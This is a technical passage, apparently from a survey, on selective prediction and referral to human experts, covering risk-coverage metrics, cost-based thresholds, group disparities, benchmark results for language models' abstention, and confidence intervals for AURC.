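For finding errors, the sensible starting point is the top probability of the most accurate predictor available, averaged over an ensemble if there is one. Anyone with a few hundred labelled cases can then test the alternatives in Cattelan and Silva's table and switch only if one does clearly better. Cattelan and Silva's own method also falls back on the top probability when the alternative doesn't improve on it. There is little reason to start with entropy when predictions are scored as right or wrong, and mutual information has performed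 even worse.

A method that worked best on ImageNet can be useless when there are only two classes, as in a yes-or-no diagnosis. Subtracting the mean then leaves raw scores of $a$ and $-a$, so the normalized score is $2^{-1/p}$ for every patient and can't rank them. The gap between the two raw scores, entropy, and top probability at any temperature all rank patients in the same order. Improving on a single network's ranking therefore requires another source, such as an ensemble or a second model trained to predict the first one's errors.

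No score has such a good record at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Ensemble disagreement was far ahead on the weather data, the highest raw score did well with new classes of image, and dropout disagreement did poorly on some of the same images. A developer has to test the candidates on the kinds of unfamiliar input the system is likely to receive. It is safer to use the best one as a separate alarm than to rank every case by it. On familiar CIFAR-10 photographs, for example, ranking by the highest raw score instead of top probability made AUGRC 13% worse.

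Detecting unfamiliar inputs is more useful for referral when the model gets more of them wrong. If a scan shows a disease that the model has no label for, the model is certain to be wrong, so referring the scan always catches an error. But the ensemble still got 47% of the shifted weather records right, so referring them all would have wasted nearly half of the expert's time.

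## What is referral worth when costs differ and experts err?

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong. A hospital refers the 200 most uncertain scans to a doctor, and 60 of the 100 errors are among them. The model classifies the remaining 800 and gets 40 wrong, so its accuracy on the retained scans is 95%, up from 90% on all 1,000. The hospital's gain depends on what the doctor does with the 200 referred scans.

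If the doctor makes no mistakes, only the model's 40 errors remain, so the whole system errs on 4% of scans. Referring 200 scans at random would leave 8%, and an oracle would leave none. A real doctor's mistakes would add to these error rates.

| Doctor's error rate on the referred scans | Doctor's errors | Model's errors | Error rate of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 40 | 4% |
| 5% | 10 | 40 | 5% |
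| 15% | 30 | 40 | 7% |
| 30% | 60 | 40 | 10% |
| 35% | 70 | 40 | 11% |
| No referral | – | 100 | 10% |

The model would have got 60 of the 200 referred scans wrong, or 30%, so referral helps only if the doctor errs on fewer than 30% of them. In general, if $J$ is the joint risk, $\phi$ the coverage and $e$ the expert's error rate on the referred cases,

$$\text{system error} = J + (1-\phi)\,e$$

The doctor's error rate on ordinary scans is a poor substitute for $e$, because scans that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. This can make uncertainty-based referral worse than random referral. Suppose the doctor errs on 3% of randomly chosen scans. Random referral then leaves 80 model errors and 6 doctor errors, for an overall error rate of 8.6%. Uncertainty-based referral has a lower rate, 7%, if the doctor errs on 15% of the uncertain scans, but a higher one, 11%, if the doctor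 errs on 35% of them.

### What the usual measures assume about the expert

Accuracy-rejection and risk-coverage curves leave out the referred cases, so accuracy on the retained scans would still be 95% if the doctor guessed at random on the 200 referred scans. The error-retention curve counts every referred case as correct.

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, make the same assumption but state the result as the accuracy of a team. They study software that screens online comments for toxicity and sends a fixed share $\alpha$ of them to human moderators. Their *oracle-model collaborative accuracy* is the accuracy over all comments when the moderators are always right, which is one minus the joint risk. They split it into two parts:

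$$\text{collaborative accuracy} = \text{base accuracy} + \alpha \times \text{review efficiency}$$

Review efficiency is the share of referred cases that the model would have got wrong. For the 1,000 scans, the formula gives 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 96%. If the expert also makes mistakes, we can subtract the expert's error rate from the review efficiency, so a 15% error rate gives 90% + 0.2 × (30% − 15%) = 93%.

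Kivlichan and colleagues trained their models on Wikipedia discussions and tested them on both Wikipedia discussions and comments from about 50 news sites. They compared sending moderators the most uncertain comments with the common practice of sending the ones that look most toxic. Choosing by uncertainty gave the better overall system at every review capacity they tried, from 0.1% to 20% of comments. It raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. Monte Carlo dropout sometimes had the highest review efficiency but never produced the best overall system, because its predictions were weaker.

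The moderators in these experiments were simulated. Real moderators would probably disagree with the labels fairly often on the most uncertain comments, since people differ about what is toxic.

### How people do on the referred cases

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) considers the strengths of both the model and the human reviewer in telling Serengeti photographs with animals from empty ones. The system referred 1,297 of about 150,000 test photographs. The model was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept but only 57.7% of the referred ones, so a reviewer would help by getting more than 57.7% of the referred photographs right.

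Human labels were wrong for 15,990 of the 150,000 photographs, or about 11%, and most of those photographs contained animals. The system took this into account and referred more empty photographs than ones with animals. If people were as accurate on the referred photographs as on the rest, they would easily outperform the model on them, but the overall error rate doesn't show whether they were.

The possible gain in accuracy is small. The referred photographs contain about 550 of the model's roughly 3,800 errors, so even perfect reviewers would lower the system's error rate only from about 2.5% to 2.2%. The saving in labour is much larger. At a referral rate of 1%, reviewers would spend at most about three hours a month on the photographs, compared with 302 hours for reviewing all of them.

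In medicine, the expert often sees the model's prediction too, and a wrong prediction can mislead them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tests whether withholding bad predictions helps clinicians checking patients for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Of 135 predictions, the system could withhold only 28, which had an average accuracy of 10%. The other 107 had an average accuracy of 91%. The researchers used the known answers to choose the 28, which separates the effect of withholding a prediction from the quality of the uncertainty score.

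Withholding the bad predictions reduced their overall harm to clinicians' decisions but increased missed diagnoses (false negatives). A retention curve for the same predictions would have shown error falling from about 26% to 7%, with no missed diagnoses among the withheld cases. The expert's error rate $e$ may therefore depend on the referral system, including the information it gives the expert, so a hospital can't simply take $e$ from a study of doctors working alone.

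### Choosing an operating point by cost

A doctor's time also costs money. Let $\lambda$ be the cost of one referral as a fraction of the cost of one error. If an error costs $1,000 and a doctor's reading costs $100, then $\lambda = 0.1$. The average cost per case, measured in errors, is

$$J + (1-\phi)(e + \lambda)$$

Referring another group of cases lowers the total cost if the model's error rate on that group is above $e + \lambda$. The table continues the example of 1,000 scans with a doctor who makes no mistakes. The last three columns give the total cost, measured in errors.

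| Scans referred | Errors among the last 100 referred | Model errors left | Cost at $\lambda = 0.05$ | Cost at $\lambda = 0.10$ | Cost at $\lambda = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 40 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 85 |
| 200 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 90 |
| 300 | 12 | 28 | 43 | 58 | 103 |
| 400 | 6 | 22 | 42 | 62 | 122 |
| 500 | 3 | 19 | 44 | 69 | 144 |

Total cost is lowest when 400 scans are referred at $\lambda = 0.05$, 300 at 0.10 and 100 at 0.25. The 0.10 column also applies to a doctor who costs nothing but errs on 10% of the scans, because total cost depends only on the sum $e + \lambda$, not on how it is split.

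The average error rate over all the referred scans is the wrong basis for deciding how many to refer. The first 300 contain 72 errors, a rate of 24%, which is well above $\lambda = 0.15$. But the last 100 of them contain only 12 errors, a rate of 12%, so referring those costs more than it saves.

Condessa and colleagues use the same cost model to compare two operating points. Referring more cases is better when $\lambda$ is below the model's error rate on the additional cases. When comparing 200 referrals with none, that limit is 30%, the same as the break-even error rate for a doctor whose time costs nothing.

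They also propose measures for when the costs are unknown. *Classification quality* is the share of all cases where the system either retained a right prediction or referred a wrong one. For 200 referrals it is (760 + 60)/1,000 = 82%, compared with 90% for no referral at all. Referral looks harmful here, even though it removes 60 errors, because classification quality counts referring a right prediction as just as bad as retaining a wrong one. With base error $r$, it equals $1 + r - 2\left(J + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\phi)\right)$, so it ranks operating points as if a referral cost half as much as an error. That cost is far too high if an error is a missed cancer and a referral takes a few minutes of a radiologist's time.

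Their other new measure, *rejection quality*, divides the ratio of wrong to right predictions among the referred cases by the same ratio among all cases. Here it is (60/140)/(100/900) = 3.9, compared with about 1 for random referral. It measures how well the system picks cases to refer, but not whether referring them was worth the cost.

Cost also explains why two models whose curves cross can both be good choices. Suppose model X is the one in the table above, and model Y makes more errors but ranks them better.

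| Scans referred | Errors left with X | Errors left with Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 120 |
| 100 | 60 | 62 |
| 200 | 40 | 34 |
| 300 | 28 | 20 |
| 400 | 22 | 14 |

At $\lambda = 0.10$, the best cost is 58 with X and 50 with Y, each with 300 referrals. At $\lambda = 0.50$, it is 100 with X (no referrals) and 112 with Y. The best costs are equal at $\lambda = 0.26$, with Y lower below that value and X lower above it. If two joint risk curves cross and both get steadily flatter as referral increases, as these do, each model must have the lower best cost for some range of $\lambda$.

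Hanczar proposes plotting total cost against the cost of a rejection, $\lambda$, in what he calls the cost-reject space. A system with a fixed threshold is a straight line in this plot, because its total cost rises in proportion to $\lambda$. Someone who knows roughly what a referral costs can find that value on the horizontal axis and choose the system whose line is lowest there.

### When one kind of error is worse

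So far every error has had the same cost, but missing a disease is usually much worse than raising a false alarm. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) criticizes accuracy for treating the two as equal. It points out that if a model's probabilities are well calibrated, the costs determine the threshold for calling a patient ill.

With referral there are two thresholds. Let a missed disease cost $M$, a false alarm $F$, and a referral to a doctor who makes no mistakes $R$. For a patient whose probability of disease is $p$, the expected cost is $pM$ if the model answers "healthy" and $(1-p)F$ if it answers "ill". The model should refer the patient when both are greater than $R$, which means

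$$\frac{R}{M} < p < 1-\frac{R}{F}$$

If $M = 100$, $F = 5$ and $R = 1$, the model should refer everyone with a probability of disease between 1% and 80%. A curve that ranks patients by top probability instead refers those closest to 50% first, so it would refer a patient with an 85% probability before one with a 5% probability. Yet only the patient at 5% should be referred. For that patient, "ill" is the answer with the lower expected cost, and it still costs 4.75, well above the referral cost of 1. For the patient at 85%, answering "ill" has an expected cost of only 0.75.

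Flores and colleagues note that a model can support the best decision even if it is calibrated only near the threshold. In this example, the model's probabilities would need to be accurate near 1% and near 80%. Accuracy near 1% may be hard to achieve, since it takes a lot of data to tell a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk.

People often can't agree on exact costs. Decision curve analysis, a method from medical statistics, plots a model's net benefit against the threshold that the costs imply, so readers can look up the net benefit at their own threshold. Flores and colleagues note that the method's developers have avoided using the area under this curve, which leaves no summary number for comparing models whose curves cross. Flores and colleagues average a cost-weighted score over a limited range of possible disease prevalences. One could do the same for referral by averaging the cost over the values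 of $\lambda$ that a hospital considers plausible.

### When the important class is rare

If a disease is rare, accuracy mostly measures how well the model recognizes healthy people. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 patients are ill, and the hospital refers the 200 whose predictions are most uncertain.

| | All patients | Retained | Referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, and the model detects it | 30 | 2 | 28 |
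| Ill, and the model misses it | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Healthy, with a false alarm | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| Healthy, and the model is right | 910 | 780 | 130 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 97.8% | |
| Precision | 43% | 33% | |
| Recall | 60% | 12.5% | |

Precision is the share of patients the model calls ill who are ill, and recall is the share of ill patients it detects. Accuracy on the retained patients rises to 97.8%, although the model now misses 14 of the 16 ill patients among them.

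Fischer and Wollstadt (2023), in *Precision and Recall Reject Curves*, propose plotting precision and recall on the retained cases against the share retained. They tested this on 147 patients with adrenal tumours, 45 of whom had cancer. When only a small share was retained, accuracy rose while precision and recall fell, so they conclude that accuracy overestimates performance in that range.

However, the results at the lowest coverages are weak evidence. Fischer and Wollstadt tested on about 15 patients at a time, so at 20% coverage about three were retained, perhaps one of them with cancer. If no retained patient has cancer, recall is zero divided by zero, and the average recall depends on how the software handles that case.

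Recall on the retained patients can also make good referral look bad. In the table, it falls from 60% to 12.5% mainly because the hospital sent most of the ill patients to a doctor. If the doctor makes no mistakes, the whole system detects 36 of the 50 ill patients, or 72%, compared with 60% for the model alone. The model would have detected 28 of the 34 ill patients it referred, so referral improves detection as long as the doctor detects more than 28 of them (82%). This threshold has to be calculated from the patient counts, because neither the accuracy curve nor the recall curve gives it.

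In *Stacked Confusion Reject Plots (SCORE)*, Hasler and Fischer (2024) stack the number of retained cases for each combination of true and predicted class at each level of coverage. In their simulated example, accuracy stays roughly level until coverage drops below 30% and then climbs steeply. If the smaller class stands for ill patients, the plot shows that accuracy climbs because there are fewer healthy people with false alarms among the retained cases, while the number of correctly detected ill patients hardly changes. It also shows how many ill patients the system refers, which an accuracy curve does not show.

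Some users care more about ranking people by risk than about yes-or-no answers. A lender, for example, may judge a model by its AUC, which is how often it scores a defaulter as riskier than a non-defaulter. In *AUC-based Selective Classification*, Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022) compared their algorithm, AUCROSS, with a standard rule that refers the applicants whose scores are nearest 50%. AUCROSS also refers applicants within a band of scores, but it uses the AUC and the share of defaulters to place the band.

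The table shows the AUC on retained cases as target coverage falls from 99% to 75%. The positive class is the one the model is meant to find, such as defaulters.

| Data set | Positive class | Standard rule | AUCROSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveMe (credit) | 6.7% | 0.861 → 0.738 | 0.868 → 0.904 |
| UCICredit (credit) | 22.1% | 0.772 → 0.695 | 0.772 → 0.809 |
| Adult | 24.6% | 0.928 → 0.958 | 0.929 → 0.963 |

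On GiveMe, few applicants have a score near 50%, and those who do are unusually likely to default. The standard rule refers them first. Most of the remaining defaulters received low risk scores, which are hard to distinguish from everyone else's.

Class imbalance, which Pugnana and Ruggieri connect with the falling AUC, can't fully explain it. UCICredit and Adult have similar proportions of positive cases, yet the standard rule lowered the AUC on one and raised it on the other. The models separated the classes much better on Adult to begin with, which probably matters as much as the imbalance. AUCROSS improved the AUC, but it was less accurate on the retained cases than methods that aim for accuracy.

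### Average gains and group losses

A curve for a whole population can also hide what happens to a group within it. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), using five data sets where models tend to rely on misleading shortcuts. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs from chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may still need a diagnosis.

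Average accuracy rose with referral on all five data sets. Accuracy for the worst group, meaning the one with the lowest accuracy before any referral, did not always follow:

- On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to identify hair colour, it fell as referral increased.
- On the chest X-rays, on photographs of birds and on online comments, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell.
- On pairs of sentences, where the task was to decide whether one follows from the other, it rose from 65% to 75% when the system referred half of all cases. The second-worst group went from 77% to 95%.

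Average performance and performance on the worst group can move in opposite directions. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 scans come from a minority group and account for 40 of the model's 100 errors.

| Group | Error rate before referral | Scans referred | Errors among them | Error rate on retained scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (900 scans) | 6.7% | 175 | 54 | 0.8% |
| Minority (100 scans) | 40% | 25 | 6 | 45% |
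| All | 10% | 200 | 60 | 5% |

The overall error rate halves, but the error rate on the minority's retained scans rises. The model was wrong on only 24% of the minority scans it referred, so it was more confident about many of its errors on this group than about its correct answers. Jones and colleagues also found unusually many confident errors in the worst-performing groups in their data.

To judge whether a system treats groups unevenly, they compare it with a *group-agnostic reference*, which retains the same total numbers of correct and incorrect predictions as the real system but chooses them at random, regardless of group. In the example, the reference would retain about 16 errors and 51 correct predictions for the minority group, for an error rate of 24% instead of 45%. The real systems did substantially worse than this reference for the worst groups.

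These results concern only the retained cases. If the expert makes no mistakes, referral cannot increase any group's total errors. In the example, the minority's errors fall from 40 to 34. But the minority benefits far less from the doctor's time than the majority, whose errors fall from 60 to 6, and a minority patient whose scan is not referred faces a higher risk of error than the 5% average for retained cases.

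Jones and colleagues got better results by changing the training instead of the referral rule. They used group DRO, which trains the model to do well on the group where it performs worst. The resulting models had similar accuracy across groups before referral, and referral then improved it for every group. The method requires each training example's group label, which a hospital may not have recorded.

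### Costs that differ from case to case

In their benchmark UtilityBench, Lei and colleagues give every wrong answer its own cost. They prove that AURC can't distinguish between systems whose errors differ only in cost. Suppose two systems give the same ten answers, two of them wrong. One error is on a drug dose, with a cost of 20, and the other is on an algebra exercise, with a cost of 1. The first system ranks the algebra error fourth by confidence and the dose error tenth. The second system swaps them.

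Both systems have errors at positions 4 and 10, so their selective risk is the same at every coverage, and so are their AURC and E-AURC. But the first system withholds the dangerous answer as soon as it refers anything, while the second keeps it until it has refused seven questions. For $n$ questions, swapping two errors at positions $j < k$ with costs $L_a < L_b$ changes the area under the utility curve by

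$$\frac{k-j}{n^2}\,(L_b - L_a)$$

which is 1.14 in this example, on a scale where a right answer is worth 1. The same argument applies to the failure AUROC and to AUGRC when they count each answer only as right or wrong.

Multiplying each error in AURC by its cost doesn't fully solve the problem. Lei and colleagues compare an answer that has a 10% chance of being right and a cost of 0.1 if wrong with one that has a 90% chance and a cost of 1. The expected costs are 0.09 and 0.10, so a cost-weighted AURC would favour keeping the first answer, although it is very likely wrong, because the metric ignores the value of being right. For questions that have an answer, this can be fixed by setting the loss for an error to $1 + L$, where $L$ is its cost, which also counts the right answer that the user didn't get. The expected losses are then 0.99 and 0.20, so the second answer is correctly favoured.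 With that loss, AUGRC ranks systems that answer every question in the same order as the utility area does.

UtilityBench scores a right answer as +1 and a wrong one as $-L$. Half the questions lack the information needed to answer them, and refusing one of these scores +1. Refusing a question that does have an answer scores $-C$, where $C$ is normally 2. For a question that has an answer, a model whose chance of being right is $p$ should answer when

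$$p \ge \frac{L - C}{1 + L}$$

For a medical question with a cost of 14.6, this requires a probability of about 81%. For the question with the highest cost, 104.7, it requires 97%. Half the questions have a cost of 2 or less, and the model should always answer these because a wrong answer is no worse than a refusal.

This rule assumes that the model knows the question has an answer, but in practice determining that is a large part of the problem. Suppose the cost is 2 and there is a 50% chance that the question has no answer. Refusing then has an expected score of −0.5, and answering can match that only if the model is certain to be right whenever an answer exists, so the required probability rises from 0% to 100%.

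Lei and colleagues tested 20 language models. Their score, UtilityAUC, scales the utility area from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible).

| Model | Right answers, questions with an answer | Refusals, questions without one | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60.6% | 90.4% | 0.820 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 61.0% | 88.0% | 0.757 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60.5% | 82.1% | 0.748 |
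| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| GPT-5.1 | 67.6% | 74.1% | 0.717 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 76.4% | 0.668 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash had the best UtilityAUC of the 20 models. GPT-5.6 Sol had the most right answers but only a middling UtilityAUC, because it answered many questions that had no answer. Turning on step-by-step reasoning similarly raised the share of right answers in the four models tested, but made them refuse less often when they should. For MiMo V2.5, UtilityAUC fell from 0.748 to 0.691.

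Lei and colleagues cite Qwen3.5 Plus, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiMo V2.5 as evidence that costs matter, since the three models got nearly the same share of questions right but had different UtilityAUCs. However, the models also differed in how often they refused unanswerable questions, which could explain much of the gap. GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 make a better comparison because their refusal rates were close, and the published rates imply that each gave a wrong answer to about 27% of all questions. Haiku's lower UtilityAUC must therefore come mostly from costlier errors.

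The main comparison is weak evidence of how well the models rank their answers, because it scores every answer 1 and every refusal 0, which leaves all of a model's answers tied. In a smaller test on 3,000 questions, Lei and colleagues used the models' own stated confidence instead, and UtilityAUC rose by 0.03 to 0.065. The ranking of the 20 models could change if each had a proper confidence score.

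The costs are also uncertain. Language models judged them by picking, from four questions at a time, the one where a wrong answer would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. Lei and colleagues had 25 students do the same for 1,500 questions, and the students' ranking had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the models' ranking. That is reasonable agreement about which errors are worse, but it doesn't test how much worse they are. The statistical model behind the costs converts the odds that judges pick one question over another into a ratio of costs. So if every judge agrees that one error is slightly worse than another, the model can give it a far higher cost.

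The evaluator also chooses the penalty for a needless refusal. When Lei and colleagues varied this penalty between 0.5 and 4, the ranking of the 20 models changed little, but it changed noticeably at 8 and substantially from 16 upwards. A service where a refusal leaves someone without urgent help might reasonably choose a different model than a service where a refusal only means a short wait for a person to answer.

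## How far can a measured curve be trusted?

A curve measured on a test set is an estimate of how the system would do on future cases, and it becomes less reliable as coverage falls because fewer cases remain. Suppose the model that classifies 1,000 scans makes no errors on the 50 where it is most confident. Its risk-coverage curve is then zero at 5% coverage. But a model with a true error rate of 5.8% on such scans would get all 50 right about one time in twenty, so 5.8% is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the error rate.

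| Scans retained | Errors | Observed error | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 40 | 5.0% | 6.5% |
| 500 | 19 | 3.8% | 5.5% |
| 50 | 0 | 0% | 5.8% |

The last row has the lowest observed error but a higher limit than the row above it, so these data can't guarantee a lower error rate at 5% coverage than at 50%. One error among the 50 retained cases would raise the limit to 9.1%. Showing that the error rate is below 1% requires at least 299 retained cases with no errors, or a test set of about 6,000 at 5% coverage.

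A retention curve looks steadier at low coverage only because it divides the errors by all 1,000 scans. At 5% coverage its upper limit is 0.3%, which is the 5.8% upper limit for the retained scans multiplied by 5%.

The start of a curve can also depend on a single case. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* sorts 917 images of cervical cells into normal and abnormal. A single network made its first error at 18.3% coverage, while an ensemble of two networks made none until 72.8%. By the AURC weights, that first error contributes about 0.0019 to the single network's AURC of 0.0072 over all 917 images, nearly as much as the ensemble's 25 errors contribute together (0.0020). If the image were mislabelled, the ensemble would still have the better AURC, but the gap between 18.3% and 72.8% could mostly disappear.

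### Estimating AURC from a sample

An error's true AURC weight depends on its place in the confidence order of all possible cases, but a test set shows only its position among $n$. Zhou and colleagues derive two estimates of the weight. For an error at position $k$, counting from the most confident case, they are

$$w_k = \frac{1}{k}+\frac{1}{k+1}+\dots+\frac{1}{n} \qquad\qquad w'_k = \ln\frac{n+1}{k}$$

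Adding up either weight over the errors and dividing by $n$ gives an estimate of AURC. The first weight gives the usual AURC, and the second always gives a slightly lower value. For the ten scans in the earlier example, the two estimates are 0.153 and 0.143.

Both estimates are biased because they give too much weight to uncertain cases and too little to the most confident ones. With ten cases, the first weight can't exceed 2.93, but the true weight is above 4.6 for every case in the most confident 1% of the population. If a model makes most of its errors on uncertain cases, the usual AURC is therefore too high on average in a small test set. With a single test case, AURC is either 0 or 1, and its average is the base error rate however good the ranking is. If a model makes unusually many confident errors, AURC can instead be too low on average.

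The weights of the most confident cases are also the hardest to estimate. By Zhou and colleagues' formula, the typical error in the weight is about 0.03 for a case in the middle of 1,000, but about 1.3 for the most confident case, and a larger test set doesn't reduce the error for the most confident case. A larger test set does improve the estimate of AURC as a whole. The proven upper bound on its error shrinks at a rate of $\sqrt{\ln n / n}$, slightly slower than the $1/\sqrt{n}$ for an estimate of an ordinary error rate. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 cases reduces this bound by about 45%, though the actual error may shrink faster.

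To test the estimates, Zhou and colleagues split the test sets of several image and text collections into random batches of 8 to 1,024 cases and compared each batch's AURC with that of the whole test set. Both estimates got closer to the whole-set value as the batches grew. They also tested the training objective from *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, which equals AUGRC when no scores tie. This objective stayed well below AURC, and doubling it usually gave too high a value. That is expected, because it measures a different quantity, but it makes the objective unsuitable as an approximation of AURC.

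### Intervals and paired comparisons

The bootstrap also gives a confidence interval for any of these areas. The analyst recomputes the area on perhaps a thousand resampled test sets, and the simplest 95% interval, the percentile interval, runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results. A more elaborate version, BCa, corrects for bias and skew. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) compared the two for eleven metrics at nine sample sizes, and BCa intervals contained the true value more often in all 99 comparisons. The metrics included AUC and average precision but not AURC, so this is only indirect support for using BCa here.

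The bootstrap can't produce errors that the test set doesn't contain. If the 50 most confident scans have no errors and the next error is much further down, nearly every resample will also have no errors at 5% coverage. The bootstrap interval then shrinks to zero, although the exact binomial upper limit on the error rate is 5.8%. If the test set has a single very confident error, about 37% of resamples omit it and others include it two or three times, so the interval for AURC depends mostly on how often that case appears in the resamples.

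If several cases come from the same patient, the resampling should draw patients instead of single cases. Otherwise the interval will usually be too narrow.

To compare two uncertainty scores, the analyst should compute both areas on each resample and take the difference. Each resample contains the same hard cases for both scores, so much of the random variation cancels. Suppose two AURCs differ by 0.012, each has a standard error of 0.010, and their correlation across resamples is 0.9. Treating them as independent would give the difference a standard error of 0.014, which is larger than the difference itself. The paired standard error is 0.0045, so the difference is 2.7 standard errors from zero. The intervals for two scores can therefore overlap even when one score is clearly better.

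A bootstrap of saved predictions leaves out the variation from retraining the model. The Pap smear study captures some of it with five-fold cross-validation, which trains a new model for each fold and tests it on the fifth of the images held out from training. The ensemble had the lower AURC in all five folds, with a $p$-value of 0.028 in a paired t-test. The study rightly advises caution because the training sets overlap. The single network also made only 31 errors, about six per fold. If the two systems were equally good, one or the other would win all five independent comparisons about 6% of the time, so this consistency is encouraging but not conclusive.

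### Ties, end points and folds

Different software can compute different areas from the same predictions. One reason, covered in the earlier examples, is that some software averages the points and some joins them with straight lines, but this matters little in a large test set. Ties in confidence can matter much more. Luo and colleagues note that the usual formula for AURC assumes no two cases have the same confidence.

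Suppose the model gives the first five of the ten scans one confidence value and the last five another. The first group has one error and the second has two.

| How the software treats ties | AURC |
|---|---|
| Correct predictions first | 0.116 |
| Average over random orders | 0.235 |
| Each group enters as a whole | 0.250 |
| Errors first | 0.405 |

If the software keeps tied cases in file order, the result can be anywhere between 0.116 and 0.405. Ties like these occur in practice. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tests semantic entropy, a score computed by sampling ten answers to a question, grouping them by meaning and measuring how spread out the groups are. When all ten mean the same thing, the score is exactly zero. For Qwen3 4B, many right and wrong answers to trivia questions were tied at zero.

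The lower end of the coverage range can also change the result. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) tests a system that checks scientific claims. Two versions of the system with parts removed got every claim in one data set wrong. Their selective risk is therefore 100% at every coverage, and AURC over the full coverage range should be 1, but the paper reports 0.843 and 0.833.

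Another version was wrong on 82.5% of medical questions and gave them all the same minimal confidence. Its reported AURC is 0.413, half of 82.5%, and its reported risk at 80% coverage is 66%, or 80% of 82.5%. Both figures match a straight line from zero error at zero coverage to 82.5% error at full coverage. No threshold could produce the points between those ends, because every question has the same confidence, and answering a random 80% of the questions would still give an error rate of about 82.5%. Abdaljalil and colleagues use these versions only as diagnostics, but the same calculation would make any system with many answers tied at the highest confidence look better than it is.

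With cross-validation, the analyst can average the areas from the individual folds or compute one area from the pooled predictions. The Pap smear study reports both.

| System | Mean of five folds | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.0045 | 0.0072 |
| Ensemble | 0.0022 | 0.0020 |

The ensemble reduces AURC by 52% on the first measure and 72% on the second. The study's normalisation, which divides by the width of the coverage range, has a much smaller effect, raising the area by only about 0.5% in a fold of 183 images. Pooling changes the order because it ranks confidence values from five separately trained and calibrated models together, so an error can rank above correct predictions from a different fold. The average over folds is closer to what one trained model would do, and the study uses it for its statistical tests. However, the 18.3% and 72.8% come from the pooled curves.

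### From a sorted test set to a fixed threshold

To find the error at 80% coverage, an analyst sorts the whole test set and retains the top 80%. A working system handles cases as they arrive, so it needs a threshold in advance, and its coverage then depends on which cases come in. Even if nothing about the patients changes, a threshold that retains 80% of one sample of 1,000 scans will typically retain about two percentage points more or less than 80% of the next 1,000. The error rate also varies, and it tends to be higher than expected when someone tries many thresholds and picks the one with the most coverage that meets an error target, because that threshold will often have met the target by luck.

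Distribution shift can change coverage, error or both. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) set a threshold on a model that was given 18 frames of each video, then applied it when the model was given only six. Error stayed almost the same, at 9.4% and 9.3%, but coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. The system abstained more often when it had less evidence, as it should, although the second error rate is based on only 161 answers. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), thresholds set on one collection of long factual answers also kept error broadly near its target on another.

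Other shifts do more damage. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tests a classifier on requests, some of which fall outside the topics it can handle. When the share of these requests rose from 6.25% in the original data to 30%, only 75.3% of the answers accepted under the old threshold were right. Reweighting the data to exactly match the new mixture brought this back to 93.5%, but coverage fell to 45.5%.

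A shift is harder to correct when the right answers change but the inputs look the same, because reweighting the inputs can't help. For a mild shift of this kind, recalibrating with new labels restored precision to 91.3% only by roughly halving coverage. When the shift was twice as large, the recalibrated system refused every case. Monitoring was also slow, catching an even milder shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

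An average across tests can hide missed targets. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tests decision systems based on language models. One variant had an average error of 7.7% under shift, below its 10% target, but it exceeded the target in 9 of 27 tests. Six of those nine tests used the same random seed, one of three in the study. Another variant never exceeded the target, but only because it referred everything.

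### Setting a threshold with a stated confidence

In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed a method called selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), which adds a safety margin when choosing the threshold. *When should we trust the annotation?* describes and uses it. The user picks a target error rate and a small probability $\delta$ of exceeding it, and sets aside labelled cases for calibration. The method then works as follows:

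1. Sort the calibration cases by confidence and try a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the retained cases and the errors among them, and compute an upper limit on the true error rate with the same exact binomial method that gave 5.8% for no errors in 50.
3. If the limit is below the target, move the threshold to retain more cases. Otherwise retain fewer.
4. Repeat, halving the search range each time, and keep the threshold with the most coverage whose limit met the target.

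With $n$ calibration cases, the search tries at most $\log_2 n$ thresholds, rounded up. Each limit could be wrong by chance, so the method divides $\delta$ equally among them. For 1,000 cases and $\delta = 5\%$, each of the ten limits may have at most a 0.5% chance of being wrong. This raises the limit for 40 errors in 800 cases from 6.5% to 7.3%, and the limit for no errors in 50 cases from 5.8% to 10.1%.

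The guarantee holds for any confidence score, though a bad score will give low coverage. It requires that the model and score are fixed before calibration and that the calibration and future cases are independent draws from the same population. It limits only the average error rate over retained cases, so a minority group can still have a much higher error rate. $\delta$ is the chance that the calibration sample was misleading. If many hospitals used the method with $\delta = 5\%$, up to one in twenty could end up with a threshold whose true error rate is above the target.

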